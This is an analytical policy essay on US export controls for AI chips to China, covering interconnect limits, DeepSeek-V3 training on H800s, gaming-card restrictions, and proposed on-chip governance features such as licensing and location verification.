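The H800 followed in March 2023. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Nvidia cut the chip's NVLink speed from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s and also reduced its speed in 64-bit arithmetic. AI training hardly uses 64-bit numbers, though scientific simulations often need them.

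The table shows how the first two versions of the rule treated six chips. Each link speed is the sum of the chip's NVLink and PCIe speeds, as the 2022 definition required.

| Chip | Speed × bit length | Link speed | Rule of October 2022 | Rule of October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 664 GB/s | License | License |
| A800 | 4,992 | 464 GB/s | Permitted | License |
| H100 | 15,832 | 1,028 GB/s | License | License |
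| H800 | 15,832 | 528 GB/s | Permitted | License |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 64 GB/s | Permitted | License or exception |
| H20 | 2,368 | 1,028 GB/s | Permitted | Permitted |

The rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded the limits on both processing speed and interconnect speed, so chips with slow links were exempt. Nvidia could therefore sell the RTX 4090 in China without a license for about a year, although the card exceeded the limit on processing speed. The H20 has a slow processor and fast links. The Bureau could have restricted it in 2023 by keeping 600 GB/s as a separate interconnect limit for data-center chips of any processing speed.

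The 2022 export rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate, so Nvidia could not comply by using a software setting that customers might reverse. The reduction in speed had to be permanent, unlike the limits on its gaming cards.

### How much the slower links cost

In May 2023, Reuters reported that industry experts expected the H800 to take 10 to 30 percent longer than the H100 for some AI tasks. A calculation with the earlier 70-billion-parameter example gives a similar result.

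If the eight chips in a server share every layer of the model, each sends about 38 gigabytes per training sequence. NVLink carries 450 GB/s in each direction on an H100 and 200 GB/s on an H800, so the exchange takes 0.08 seconds on the H100 and 0.19 seconds on the H800. At peak speed, the calculation takes 0.22 seconds on either server. If the chips cannot calculate during the exchange, the H800 server takes about 35 percent longer in total. At a more realistic 60 percent of peak speed, calculation takes up a larger share of the time, and the difference falls to 23 percent.

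This example is close to the worst case, because it uses tensor parallelism. The 2022 rule barely affected the network between servers. A 400-gigabit network card moves at most 100 GB/s in both directions combined, and the H800's PCIe connection can carry all of it. A developer who avoided tensor parallelism could therefore avoid most of the slowdown.

### Why the Commerce Department dropped the criterion

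The Commerce Department removed interconnect speed from the rule in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to "public comments, recent technological developments, and analysis of the prior rule's national security impact". It describes the new density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds".

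In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to control chips that fell below the 2022 parameters but were "still useful for training advanced AI" with military applications. The rule is inconsistent about the transfer rate. When a commenter asked how to calculate it, the Bureau replied that it "retains this parameter", but the revised entry contains only total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

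By the time the new rule stopped the sales, Nvidia had been selling the H800 for nearly seven months, by IFP's count.

### DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s

The best evidence of what a developer could do with these chips is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, after the sales had ended. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s. The model scored 88.5 percent on MMLU, and DeepSeek describes it as comparable to leading closed models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

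Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final training stages took 5,000. The total was 2.788 million, which DeepSeek converts to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

That sum covers only the final run, not earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It is also not the cost of owning such a cluster. At $30,000 per chip, the H100 price used earlier, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million before servers and networking equipment.

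At six operations per active parameter per token, DeepSeek's pre-training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, twice the total for Ant's Ling-Plus and about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Each H800 sustained about 343 TFLOP/s, or 35 percent of its 16-bit peak. Ant's reported cost implies only 21 percent for its Device D, which had the computing speed of an H100 or H800. Part of DeepSeek's advantage came from using 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of communication.

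### How DeepSeek kept the chips busy

Training a mixture-of-experts model requires an additional exchange. Each layer's experts sit on different chips, so every token must travel to the experts the router chooses, and the results must travel back. In DeepSeek-V3's training, this traffic crossed between servers, and the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report estimates that it would take about as long as the computing. If the chips had waited for each exchange to finish, the run would have taken almost twice as long.

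DeepSeek's main remedy was a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which divides the work on each micro-batch into small pieces and pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. While tokens from one are in transit, the chip computes on the other. DeepSeek reports that this overlapped nearly all of the communication between experts with computation. The schedule also reduces idle time in the pipeline.

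The company also had the router send each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crossed the network once for each of those servers, and NVLink then distributed it to the right chips inside. NVLink reached 160 GB/s per chip in practice, compared with 50 GB/s for the network. At that ratio, a token could use an average of 3.2 experts in each server before NVLink became the slower part. Each token used eight experts, or two per server if they were spread evenly over four.

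NVLink therefore had spare capacity even after Nvidia cut its speed by more than half. In this design, the H100's faster NVLink would probably have shortened training very little.

DeepSeek also saved enough memory to train without tensor parallelism, which Zhao and colleagues say would have been inefficient with the H800's links. Each server had eight 400-gigabit network cards, one for each chip. DeepSeek still reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, which left fewer for computation. An H100 cluster with the same design would also have needed some of its units for this.

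The GPU-hours do not include the work of designing the software, and a company with less skilled engineers might not manage that work. DeepSeek also never trained the same model on H100s. With faster links, it might have chosen a design that produced a better model for the same computing power.

### A fast chip with slower links

The H800 kept the H100's full speed in the arithmetic used for AI. Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s therefore tested a 56 percent cut in NVLink speed on a chip that was otherwise among the fastest available, and it is weak evidence about chips with less computing power. At the same utilization, pre-training the model on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year. Gaming cards also have less computing power than the H800, and an RTX 4090D's link to other chips is about one-sixth as fast as the H800's NVLink.

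A much lower limit on link speed might also have worked better. The H800's NVLink, at 400 GB/s, was still four times as fast as the network card assigned to each chip. A cap below 100 GB/s on the combined speed of all a chip's links would have slowed the traffic between servers, which DeepSeek's design depended on.

The 2022 rule also set a separate limit on supercomputers, which might have stopped the cluster. IFP argues that DeepSeek probably exceeded it. The H800 performs about 495 trillion operations per second in Nvidia's 32-bit matrix format, so 2,048 of them reach about five times the limit of 200 quadrillion operations per second. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the total would be only 137 quadrillion, below the limit. Whether the limit would have stopped the cluster depended on which format the Bureau counted and on what the exporter knew about the cluster.

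Fast links have since become more important for inference. Zhao and colleagues calculated how quickly DeepSeek-V3 could answer a user if each chip held one expert. With 400-gigabit network cards, the two data exchanges in each layer take 121 microseconds. The system alternates between two groups of requests, which doubles the time to 242 microseconds per layer. The model has 61 layers, so each token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, and the user receives at most 67 tokens per second.

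The same calculation for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a newer system that connects 72 chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, gives a maximum of about 1,200 tokens per second. Both figures are theoretical, but the eighteenfold difference is far larger than the slowdown experts expected from the H800. Models that reason at length before answering benefit most from this speed. A limit on interconnect speed today could therefore restrict fast inference more than it restricts training.

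### Nvidia's limits on gaming cards

Nvidia restricts the interconnect on its gaming cards more severely than the 2022 rule restricted it on data-center chips. The RTX 3090 had an NVLink connector, but the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 do not, so these cards exchange data over PCIe. Nvidia also disables direct transfers between them, so data going from one card to another must pass through the computer's main memory.

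When Luo and colleagues prepared their RTX 5090 cluster for Puro-2B, they found that Nvidia enforced these transfer limits in software and that the cards' hardware could exchange data directly. They removed the limits and measured the difference.

| Measurement | With Nvidia's limits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Between two cards, one direction | 31.5 GB/s | 56 GB/s |
| Between two cards, both directions together | 32 GB/s | 111 GB/s |
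| Delay before a transfer arrives | 14.3 microseconds | 0.4 microseconds |
| All-reduce, four cards attached to one processor | 16.33 GB/s | 46.31 GB/s |
| All-reduce, eight cards in one server | 14.75 GB/s | 27.34 GB/s |
| All-reduce, 24 cards in three servers | 8.87 GB/s | 19.93 GB/s |

The speeds between two cards came close to the PCIe connection's physical maximum of 64 GB/s in each direction. Software changes cannot exceed that limit, and Nvidia does not support them. Luo and colleagues warn that direct transfers can be slower on some computers because traffic between many cards gets congested.

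Nvidia's limits slowed training much less than they slowed transfers. In the second phase of Puro-2B, each card held roughly half a billion parameters. Exchanging the gradient for those parameters takes about 0.10 seconds at 19.93 GB/s and 0.23 seconds at 8.87 GB/s, while a training step took about 4.1 seconds. By this estimate, the limits would have made the second phase about 3 percent longer.

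That estimate may be too low, because the 96 cards probably did not reach the speed measured on 24. If gradient exchange caused all of the second phase's slowdown not explained by pipeline idle time, the limits would have made the phase about 16 percent longer. Luo and colleagues note that other teams can run the same recipe under Nvidia's limits, but with slower communication.

Developers can also work around the limits without removing them. Schultheis and Alistarh nearly doubled the speed of four RTX 4090s with their own communication code. The same code raised the speed of four L40S cards, which can exchange data directly, only from 9,500 to 9,900 tokens per second, so most of the gain on the gaming cards came from reducing the effect of the restriction.

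Nvidia's license terms keep gaming cards off most public rental platforms but have not stopped companies from buying them for their own data centers. Nvidia would have to find out that a company was breaking the terms and then enforce them in court, which is difficult in China.

Nvidia also limits computing speed. According to Luo and colleagues, it artificially halves the speed of the RTX 5090's matrix units when they add up results in 32 bits, the usual method in training. This hardly affects games. Developers cannot avoid the limit by sending data another way, and the team still had to work within it.

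### What a hardware limit would need

Nvidia could make the block on direct transfers permanent by disabling the function in the chip. An export rule could require this by reusing the 2022 wording about chips that are "programmable to have" a certain transfer rate. The requirement would affect only new cards, so Chinese companies could keep using the ones they already own.

A permanent block would at best restore the slower speeds that Luo and colleagues measured. Data could still travel through the computer's memory, and an ordinary network card could send it from there to other servers. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 RTX 5090s, slowing the all-reduce from 20 to 8.87 GB/s would lengthen training from 47 days to 50 under the best arrangement at the original batch size.

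A stricter limit would have to slow the PCIe connection itself. Games need the same connection to load images, objects and instructions, and the hardware cannot easily distinguish this data from gradients. A chip could instead check which other chips it is working with, but that requires a different kind of control from a speed limit.

The table estimates how different PCIe limits would affect the example run. It assumes that an all-reduce reaches half of the limit, slightly more than the 43 percent in the eight-card test, and leaves out traffic between pipeline stages. The last column gives the time to fill the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, as a rough indication of the effect on games.

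| PCIe speed in each direction | Gradient exchange per step | Training time | Time to fill the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB/s, direct transfers possible | 0.7 s | 47 days | 0.5 s |
| 64 GB/s, direct transfers blocked | 1.6 s | 50 days | 0.5 s |
| 16 GB/s | 1.8 s | 51 days | 2 s |
| 4 GB/s | 7 s | 71 days | 8 s |
| 1 GB/s | 28 s | At least 152 days | 32 s |

At 1 GB/s, traffic between pipeline stages would become a second obstacle. Each card sends about 10.7 gigabytes of activations and their gradients per step, which would take 21 seconds, compared with about 9 seconds of computing. At 4 GB/s the transfer would take about 5 seconds, and the card could do most of it while computing.

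Developers would adapt to the limit by interleaving fewer groups of layers or by using low-communication training. But low-communication training would prevent separate groups of cards from sharing optimizer data at every step, so it would require more memory per card or longer pipelines.

### The cost to gamers

A limit of 16 GB/s would probably make little difference to gamers. A game loads most of its data into the card's memory in advance and then sends smaller updates. Hardware reviewers testing fast cards in older, slower slots have generally found that cutting the bandwidth to a quarter lowers frame rates by only a few percent, with larger losses in some games. Nvidia gives the RTX 5060 Ti half as many PCIe lanes as the RTX 5090. If the loss were 3 percent and buyers valued a card in proportion to its speed, the limit would reduce the value of a $1,999 card by about $60.

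But a limit that mild would also delay a training cluster by only a few days. At 4 GB/s, training would take about 50% longer, and the effect on games would be more noticeable. A game running at 100 frames per second could load at most 40 megabytes per frame, about the size of one uncompressed 4K image. Games that constantly load new scenery might stutter, especially on cards with too little memory to hold everything. Video editors and engineers who move large files to and from the card would also lose time.

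The government could spare most buyers by applying the limit only to exports. Nvidia already makes special gaming cards for China and could give only those a slower PCIe connection. Chinese gamers would still be affected, and smugglers would have another reason to prefer the ordinary version.

Even the 4 GB/s limit would hardly affect prefilling. According to Zhao and colleagues, a card would have to pass on about 70 kilobytes of intermediate results per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. For a 2,000-token prompt, the transfer would take 0.04 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.16 for Qwen.

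## Design studies for governance features on every chip

On-chip governance features are functions in a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) whose effect depends on how or where someone uses the chip. They are meant to be more selective than a speed limit on a card's links, which slows games and training alike. A feature could check which other chips the chip is connected to, require regular permission from a regulator, or report roughly where the chip is.

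Researchers have designed these features mostly for data-center GPUs. If those GPUs stopped working in unauthorized clusters but gaming GPUs still worked, Chinese developers would have another reason to buy gaming GPUs. They bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026 because AI chips were scarce, and they would probably do the same if AI chips became harder to use.

### Features in exchange for permission to export

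The Bureau of Industry and Security took comments on its October 2023 rule until December 18 of that year, and asked, among other things, for technical solutions that would let manufacturers export chips that 3A090 otherwise restricts. For example, Nvidia might sell China a fast chip that could not be used to train large models. In January 2024 the research organization RAND published a working paper on this question, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues. The paper examined two designs, the fixed set and offline licensing.

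The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) recommended a similar bargain. The Commerce Department would define a set of security and governance features, and new export restrictions would not apply to hardware that had them.

This offer gives a manufacturer no reason to change a gaming card it can already export. The data-center clause exempts the RTX 4090D, so Nvidia would gain nothing by adding a feature to it. To create an incentive, the Bureau would have to restrict cards without the feature, for example by limiting the exemption to cards that have it.

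Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes this order of steps for data-center chips, though not for sales to China. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of 2025, which was never enforced, companies in many countries could each have imported the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Burga would lower the limit to 200 for the riskier countries and keep it at 1,700 for chips with approved security features. The Bureau could apply the same principle to gaming cards.

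### The fixed set

In a fixed set, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. The manufacturer could give each chip a secret key and a list of the chips in its group. When two chips connect, each sends the other a random number to sign with its key. If the signatures belong to chips on the list, the link runs at full speed, and otherwise it stays slow.

The size of the group limits the size of the model its owner can train easily. A group of eight H200s has just enough memory to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, while eight RTX 5090s have enough for only about 16 billion parameters. To train anything larger, the owner would have to connect several groups over slow links.

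Most gamers use only one card, so a gaming card could be a set of one. But a check on neighboring cards would stop only direct transfers. Nvidia's software already blocks these, with little effect on training. Data could still reach another card through the computer's main memory, and the first card cannot detect where it ends up.

A stricter version could limit all the data a gaming card sends. Games mostly load data into the card, while in training each card sends about as much as it receives. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,000 RTX 5090s, with 40 cards in each pipeline, a card sends about 5.5 gigabytes of activations and their gradients per step. Low-communication training could make the exchange of parameter updates between pipelines rare enough to ignore.

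A limit of 1 gigabyte per second on outgoing data would then hardly lengthen the 71-day run, because the cards could send most of the data while computing. At 100 megabytes per second, sending the data would take 55 seconds per step, and the run would take at least 212 days. At 10 megabytes per second, the run would take almost six years. The limit would have to be close to the speed of a home internet connection to stop a patient developer.

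Such a low limit would cause problems for some ordinary owners. Many gaming laptops copy each finished image from the GPU to the processor's own graphics unit, which sends it to the screen. At 4K resolution and 100 frames per second, this takes about 3.3 GB/s. The manufacturer could exempt laptops, but then it would have to prevent companies from building clusters with laptop GPUs.

The fixed set would restrict inference less, and inference was the main reason Chinese companies bought the cards in 2026. If a model fits on one card, only its answers leave the card, and text needs very little bandwidth. Prefilling would slow down because the cards have to pass intermediate results to other chips.

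Some of the necessary hardware exists. Nvidia builds a security certificate into each of its data-center GPUs, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), so these chips can already prove their identity. A fixed set would also need traffic-limiting circuits that neither the driver nor the owner can change. No manufacturer had announced a GPU with this function by December 2026. Burga warns that some features will take years of research to make secure, although his draft rule would let manufacturers apply with bandwidth limits after ten months.

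### Offline licensing

Offline licensing disables or slows a chip unless it has a current license. The license is a short digital message that identifies the chip and specifies how much it may be used. The regulator or manufacturer signs the license, and the chip's firmware checks the signature. The chip counts down the permitted use and shuts down or slows when none is left. The owner can deliver the next license on a memory stick, so the chip never has to be online.

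According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), manufacturers could add its design to some existing AI chips within a year through a firmware update. The chips would need firmware verification, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggested that the H100 had all three. An attacker with physical access might still defeat the design, but doing so on thousands of chips would be difficult and expensive.

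Offline licensing remains a proposal for GPUs, although manufacturers already sell chips with functions that need a license. Intel, for example, lets customers pay to switch on extra functions in some Xeon processors after they buy them. Offline licensing would instead slow a chip below its normal speed when its license ran out.

For gaming cards, a license could limit hours of use instead of naming permitted users. Someone who plays for three hours a day uses a card for about 90 hours a month, while a training cluster runs for all 720. If every card automatically received 200 hours of full speed a month, gamers would rarely notice. A cluster would get only 28 percent of its potential computing power, so its owner would need 3.6 times as many cards to compensate.

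Some people would need more hours, such as 3D artists who render overnight or hobbyists who run AI models at home. The licensing office would have to tell them apart from front companies for a data center. Exporters face the same problem when they check customers, but the office would have far more customers to check, making much smaller purchases.

### Location verification

Location verification only reports where a chip is and does not slow it down. The most promising method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its built-in key and returns it. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the distance can be at most

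distance ≤ round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond / 2

If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a server there could not receive its answer in less than 26 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem closer only if another device answers with the chip's key.

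IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that manufacturers could probably add delay-based location checks in software at low cost. These checks are less precise than satellite positioning but, according to IAPS, harder to falsify. They have also progressed further than the other designs. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s.

Nvidia has since built its own version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional update that would work first on Blackwell, Nvidia's 2024 generation of data-center chips, and perhaps later on older ones. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, collects data such as power use, temperature and network delay. The chip signs the data with its certificate and sends it to Nvidia. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialized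 AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software.

Researchers at CSET compared signal timing with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and estimates based on a chip's network connections. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers, only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. In the researchers' simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, signal timing always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections, though they recommend physical inspections as a supplement.

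Location verification would reveal much less about gaming cards. An RTX 4090D may lawfully be in China, so a check that places it there reveals no violation. According to Burga, signal timing narrows a chip's location to an area tens to hundreds of miles wide. It therefore cannot distinguish 10,000 cards in a data center from 10,000 in homes across a large city. The check would be more useful for the RTX 5090, because it could show that a card sold in an American shop was now in China.

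If a data-center chip stops responding, the authorities have a reason to investigate, because its owner is supposed to keep it running at a known address. They have less reason to investigate a gaming card that stops responding, because its owner may have gone on vacation or put it in a drawer.

More detailed monitoring could reveal clusters. In October 2026 the security company Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, including 1,156 RTX 4090s and 160 RTX 4090Ds, through unprotected monitoring software at internet addresses in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). Lava cautioned that an internet address does not prove where the hardware is. To find clusters this way, a government would need gaming cards to report which other cards are in the same computer or network, which is far more intrusive than measuring a delay.

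### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict one use of its gaming cards. In early 2021, many people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded miners for performing huge numbers of repetitive calculations, and gamers could hardly find a card. In February, Nvidia introduced the RTX 3060 with a hash-rate limiter, which detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half without affecting games. Nvidia said that the driver, firmware and chip checked one another cryptographically so that owners could not remove the limiter. In May, it extended the limiter to new versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080.

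The limiter worked only partly, and for little more than a year. In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on some RTX 3060s. By August, miners were getting about 70 percent of full speed on the restricted cards. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

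Miners could earn money by defeating the limiter, so skilled programmers had a strong reason to try. Once one succeeded, everyone else could download the workaround. The limiter also had to detect mining from a program's behavior, which the developers of mining software could change.

AI training would be harder to recognize than Ethereum mining, which was a single known algorithm. Developers keep changing their training methods, and games use the same matrix units to sharpen images. A fixed set depends on which chips are connected and a license depends on how long they run, so neither has to identify the program. But developers could share software that defeats these features. Burga's draft rule tries to prevent this by requiring features that take significant time or money to remove from each additional chip.

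Nvidia's interests have also changed. In 2021 it sold separate mining cards without video outputs, and the limiter on its gaming cards protected those sales. In China, gaming and workstation cards are now its main way to earn money from AI, a situation IAPS had warned about. Nvidia would therefore have little commercial reason to defend a limit there.

Burga proposes these features for allied and neutral countries. He would not rely on any of them for exports to China or Russia, because a determined government might get around them. If he is right, such a feature would be a poor reason to let China buy faster gaming cards than it can now, but it could still add an obstacle for cards that China can already buy.

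### The cost of covering every card

Manufacturers sell tens of millions of gaming cards a year, so even small costs and errors add up. The extra silicon would probably be one of the smaller expenses. At the earlier assumption of $16,000 per wafer, a square millimeter costs about 23 cents. If a governance feature took up 2 square millimeters and manufacturers sold 40 million cards a year, the silicon would cost about $18 million a year. Design and testing would cost extra, but only once per chip design.

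Mistakes could be more expensive. If people keep their cards for five years, about 200 million would be in use. If the licensing system wrongly slowed one card in a thousand each year, 200,000 owners would need help or a new card.

A feature designed to detect AI training would make many more mistakes. Suppose that one million of the 200 million cards are in clusters. If the feature detected all of them but also flagged 1 percent of the others, it would slow down about two million ordinary owners' cards, or about two thirds of all the cards it restricted.

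Ordinary owners would also give up some privacy. Burga considers signal timing fully private, since the server sends only a simple signal, which reveals only the card's broad area. But a permanent key makes each card identifiable, and any server that contacts the card over the internet also has its network address. Together, the key and address could show when a person moves house or sells the card. A company with thousands of registered chips in a known building would lose much less privacy.

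Licensing would also create a valuable target for criminals. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licenses for any cluster, and someone who could forge license revocations might disable cards around the world. In early 2022, hackers stole data from Nvidia, including two certificates it had used to sign software. Monitoring software can have flaws too. The Vanguard USA reports that the tool through which Lava found the Chinese GPUs had a serious flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring. Nvidia has since fixed it.

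New features would not affect most cards already sold. Nvidia could offer them as a firmware update for cards with suitable security hardware, but a cluster's owner would have no reason to install it. Old cards also stay useful for a long time. The RTX 5090 came out more than two years after the RTX 4090 and has only about 27 percent more TPP. The million cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026 could therefore weaken a new rule for years.

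The United States could require Nvidia, AMD and Intel to include governance features on their chips, but it could not impose this on Chinese companies such as Moore Threads, which also makes gaming GPUs. Buyers who distrusted the features could switch to Chinese cards, although these are slower and have less mature software.

Opponents of the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks or inventories for exported AI chips, make the same argument about data-center chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, after which foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. The article also points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.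 But Huawei grew because American chips were restricted, and those chips had no compulsory location checks, so the figures are weak evidence of how many customers the checks themselves would drive away.

### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

Nvidia opposes such features, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Nvidia argues that either would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objects to location features, which it expects would put the systems that use the chips at risk.

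Supporters reply that the bill requires none of these things. As the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* points out, the text may not be read as requiring a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or any other mechanism that hinders how a chip works. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a reliable location report could also help chip owners comply with export rules by letting them prove that they have not diverted their chips.

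This reply works for location verification but not for the other two designs. Offline licensing disables or slows chips on purpose, and a fixed set limits their connections. Supporters of these two designs have to argue that the security benefits justify the restriction and that engineers can protect the keys.

Critics also doubt that the checks would work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* calls real-time tracking infeasible at scale and argues that a chip's location reveals little by itself, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

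Nvidia's engineers appear to have been less doubtful. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia made its own location software compulsory for some customers. This largely answers the claim that tracking data-center chips is infeasible, but not the objection that a chip's location does not reveal who uses it.

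The Chinese government has treated even proposed tracking as a threat. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had backdoors, citing American plans for location features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. TRT World reports that the regulator was concerned about possible American access to secure systems.

Beijing would have a stronger case against offline licensing, because every licensed gaming card in China would depend on an American company or agency for permission to keep working. Beijing might ban such cards, as it has banned the RTX 5090D V2. A ban would also keep new cards out of Chinese clusters, at least where it was effective, but Nvidia would lose its sales to Chinese gamers.

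### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have one year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists mechanisms that would qualify, including regular inspections, certified inventories by American companies that control the chips, and signal timing. The department could also accept other mechanisms, so an exporter might not have to change the chip.

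*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the bill's schedule and inspections. The original bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement. The department would also have two years to study stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so they might not be in place until four years after the law passed. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to "periodic" inspections because a company that knows when inspectors will come can move the chips beforehand.

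The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) covered chips classified under 3A090. That would have included the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090, but not permitted cards such as the RTX 4090D. The July 2025 draft narrowed the definition to chips marketed for AI data centers. That version would cover none of Nvidia's gaming cards, and would probably also exclude the RTX Pro 5500, which Nvidia sells as a workstation card.

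The bill came close to becoming law in late 2026. The Senate added it, along with two others, to its version of the annual defense bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House version had no comparable provisions, but congressional leaders agreed to include all three. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on December 3. The bills had changed little in the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, as it has done every year for decades.

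The other two bills deal with sales. The AI Overwatch Act would ban exports of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The RTX 5090 belongs to that generation, so the act's effect on gaming cards depends on its limits and exemptions. The Match Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

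Two other bills were not part of the package. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department require licenses for remote use of controlled chips (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in May, would pay people who report smuggling (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). Rewards could help against smuggled RTX 5090s without any change to the cards, but not against clusters of permitted cards.

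### Covering every chip or only the stronger ones

Burga argues against requiring security features on every exported AI chip, because manufacturers would have to add mechanisms that are not yet commercially viable. He makes an exception for signal timing, which existing data-center chips can support. His objection is even stronger for gaming cards, which are cheaper and far more numerous. A rule could instead cover only cards above a certain speed or memory size.

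The table compares several such rules for the current gaming cards in the earlier density table and for the RTX Pro 5500. The last two columns show which gaming card would be the best substitute and how many of that card it takes to match the peak speed of one H100.

| Chips that need the feature | Gaming cards covered | RTX Pro 5500 covered? | Best gaming card without it | Number to match an H100 |
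|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-center GPUs only | None | No | RTX 5090 | 2.4 |
| TPP of 4,800 or more | RTX 5090 | No | RTX 5090D V2 | 3.3 |
| Memory of 24 GB or more | RTX 5090, RTX 5090D V2 | Yes | RTX 5080 | 4.4 |
| TPP of 2,400 or more | The same two, RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti, AMD RX 9070 XT | Yes | RTX 5070 | 8.0 |
| Every GPU | All new cards | Yes | Older cards only | – |

A threshold at a TPP of 4,800 would miss the cards that matter most, because Chinese companies can already buy permitted cards just below it. A memory threshold would cover the RTX Pro 5500 but not the RTX 5080, which has 16 gigabytes of memory and more than half the RTX 5090's speed. The rule would have to count the memory that a processor can support, so that workshops couldn't evade it by adding memory later.

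A threshold at a TPP of 2,400 would leave much weaker substitutes outside the rule. Matching the peak speed of 1,000 RTX 5090s would take about 3,400 RTX 5070s, which have only 12 gigabytes of memory each. If the RTX 5070s were arranged in pipelines of 35, each pipeline would receive 10 or 11 of the 1,025 sequences in a batch and be idle about 76 percent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter example would take more than three times as long as on RTX 5090s in their best arrangement. Extending the rule to every GPU would make it harder to use even these weaker cards, but it would also cover millions of cheap cards that are of little use for large models.

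Manufacturers could add governance features to the stronger cards by changing a few chip designs. The RTX 5090 and RTX 5090D V2 share one die, and so do the RTX 5080 and RTX 5070 Ti. Nvidia would have to change two designs to cover all four, and AMD one to cover the RX 9070 XT. Nvidia also uses its largest gaming dies in workstation cards, so the same changes would cover many of those. A feature in the die would stay with the processor if a workshop replaced the memory or the cooler.
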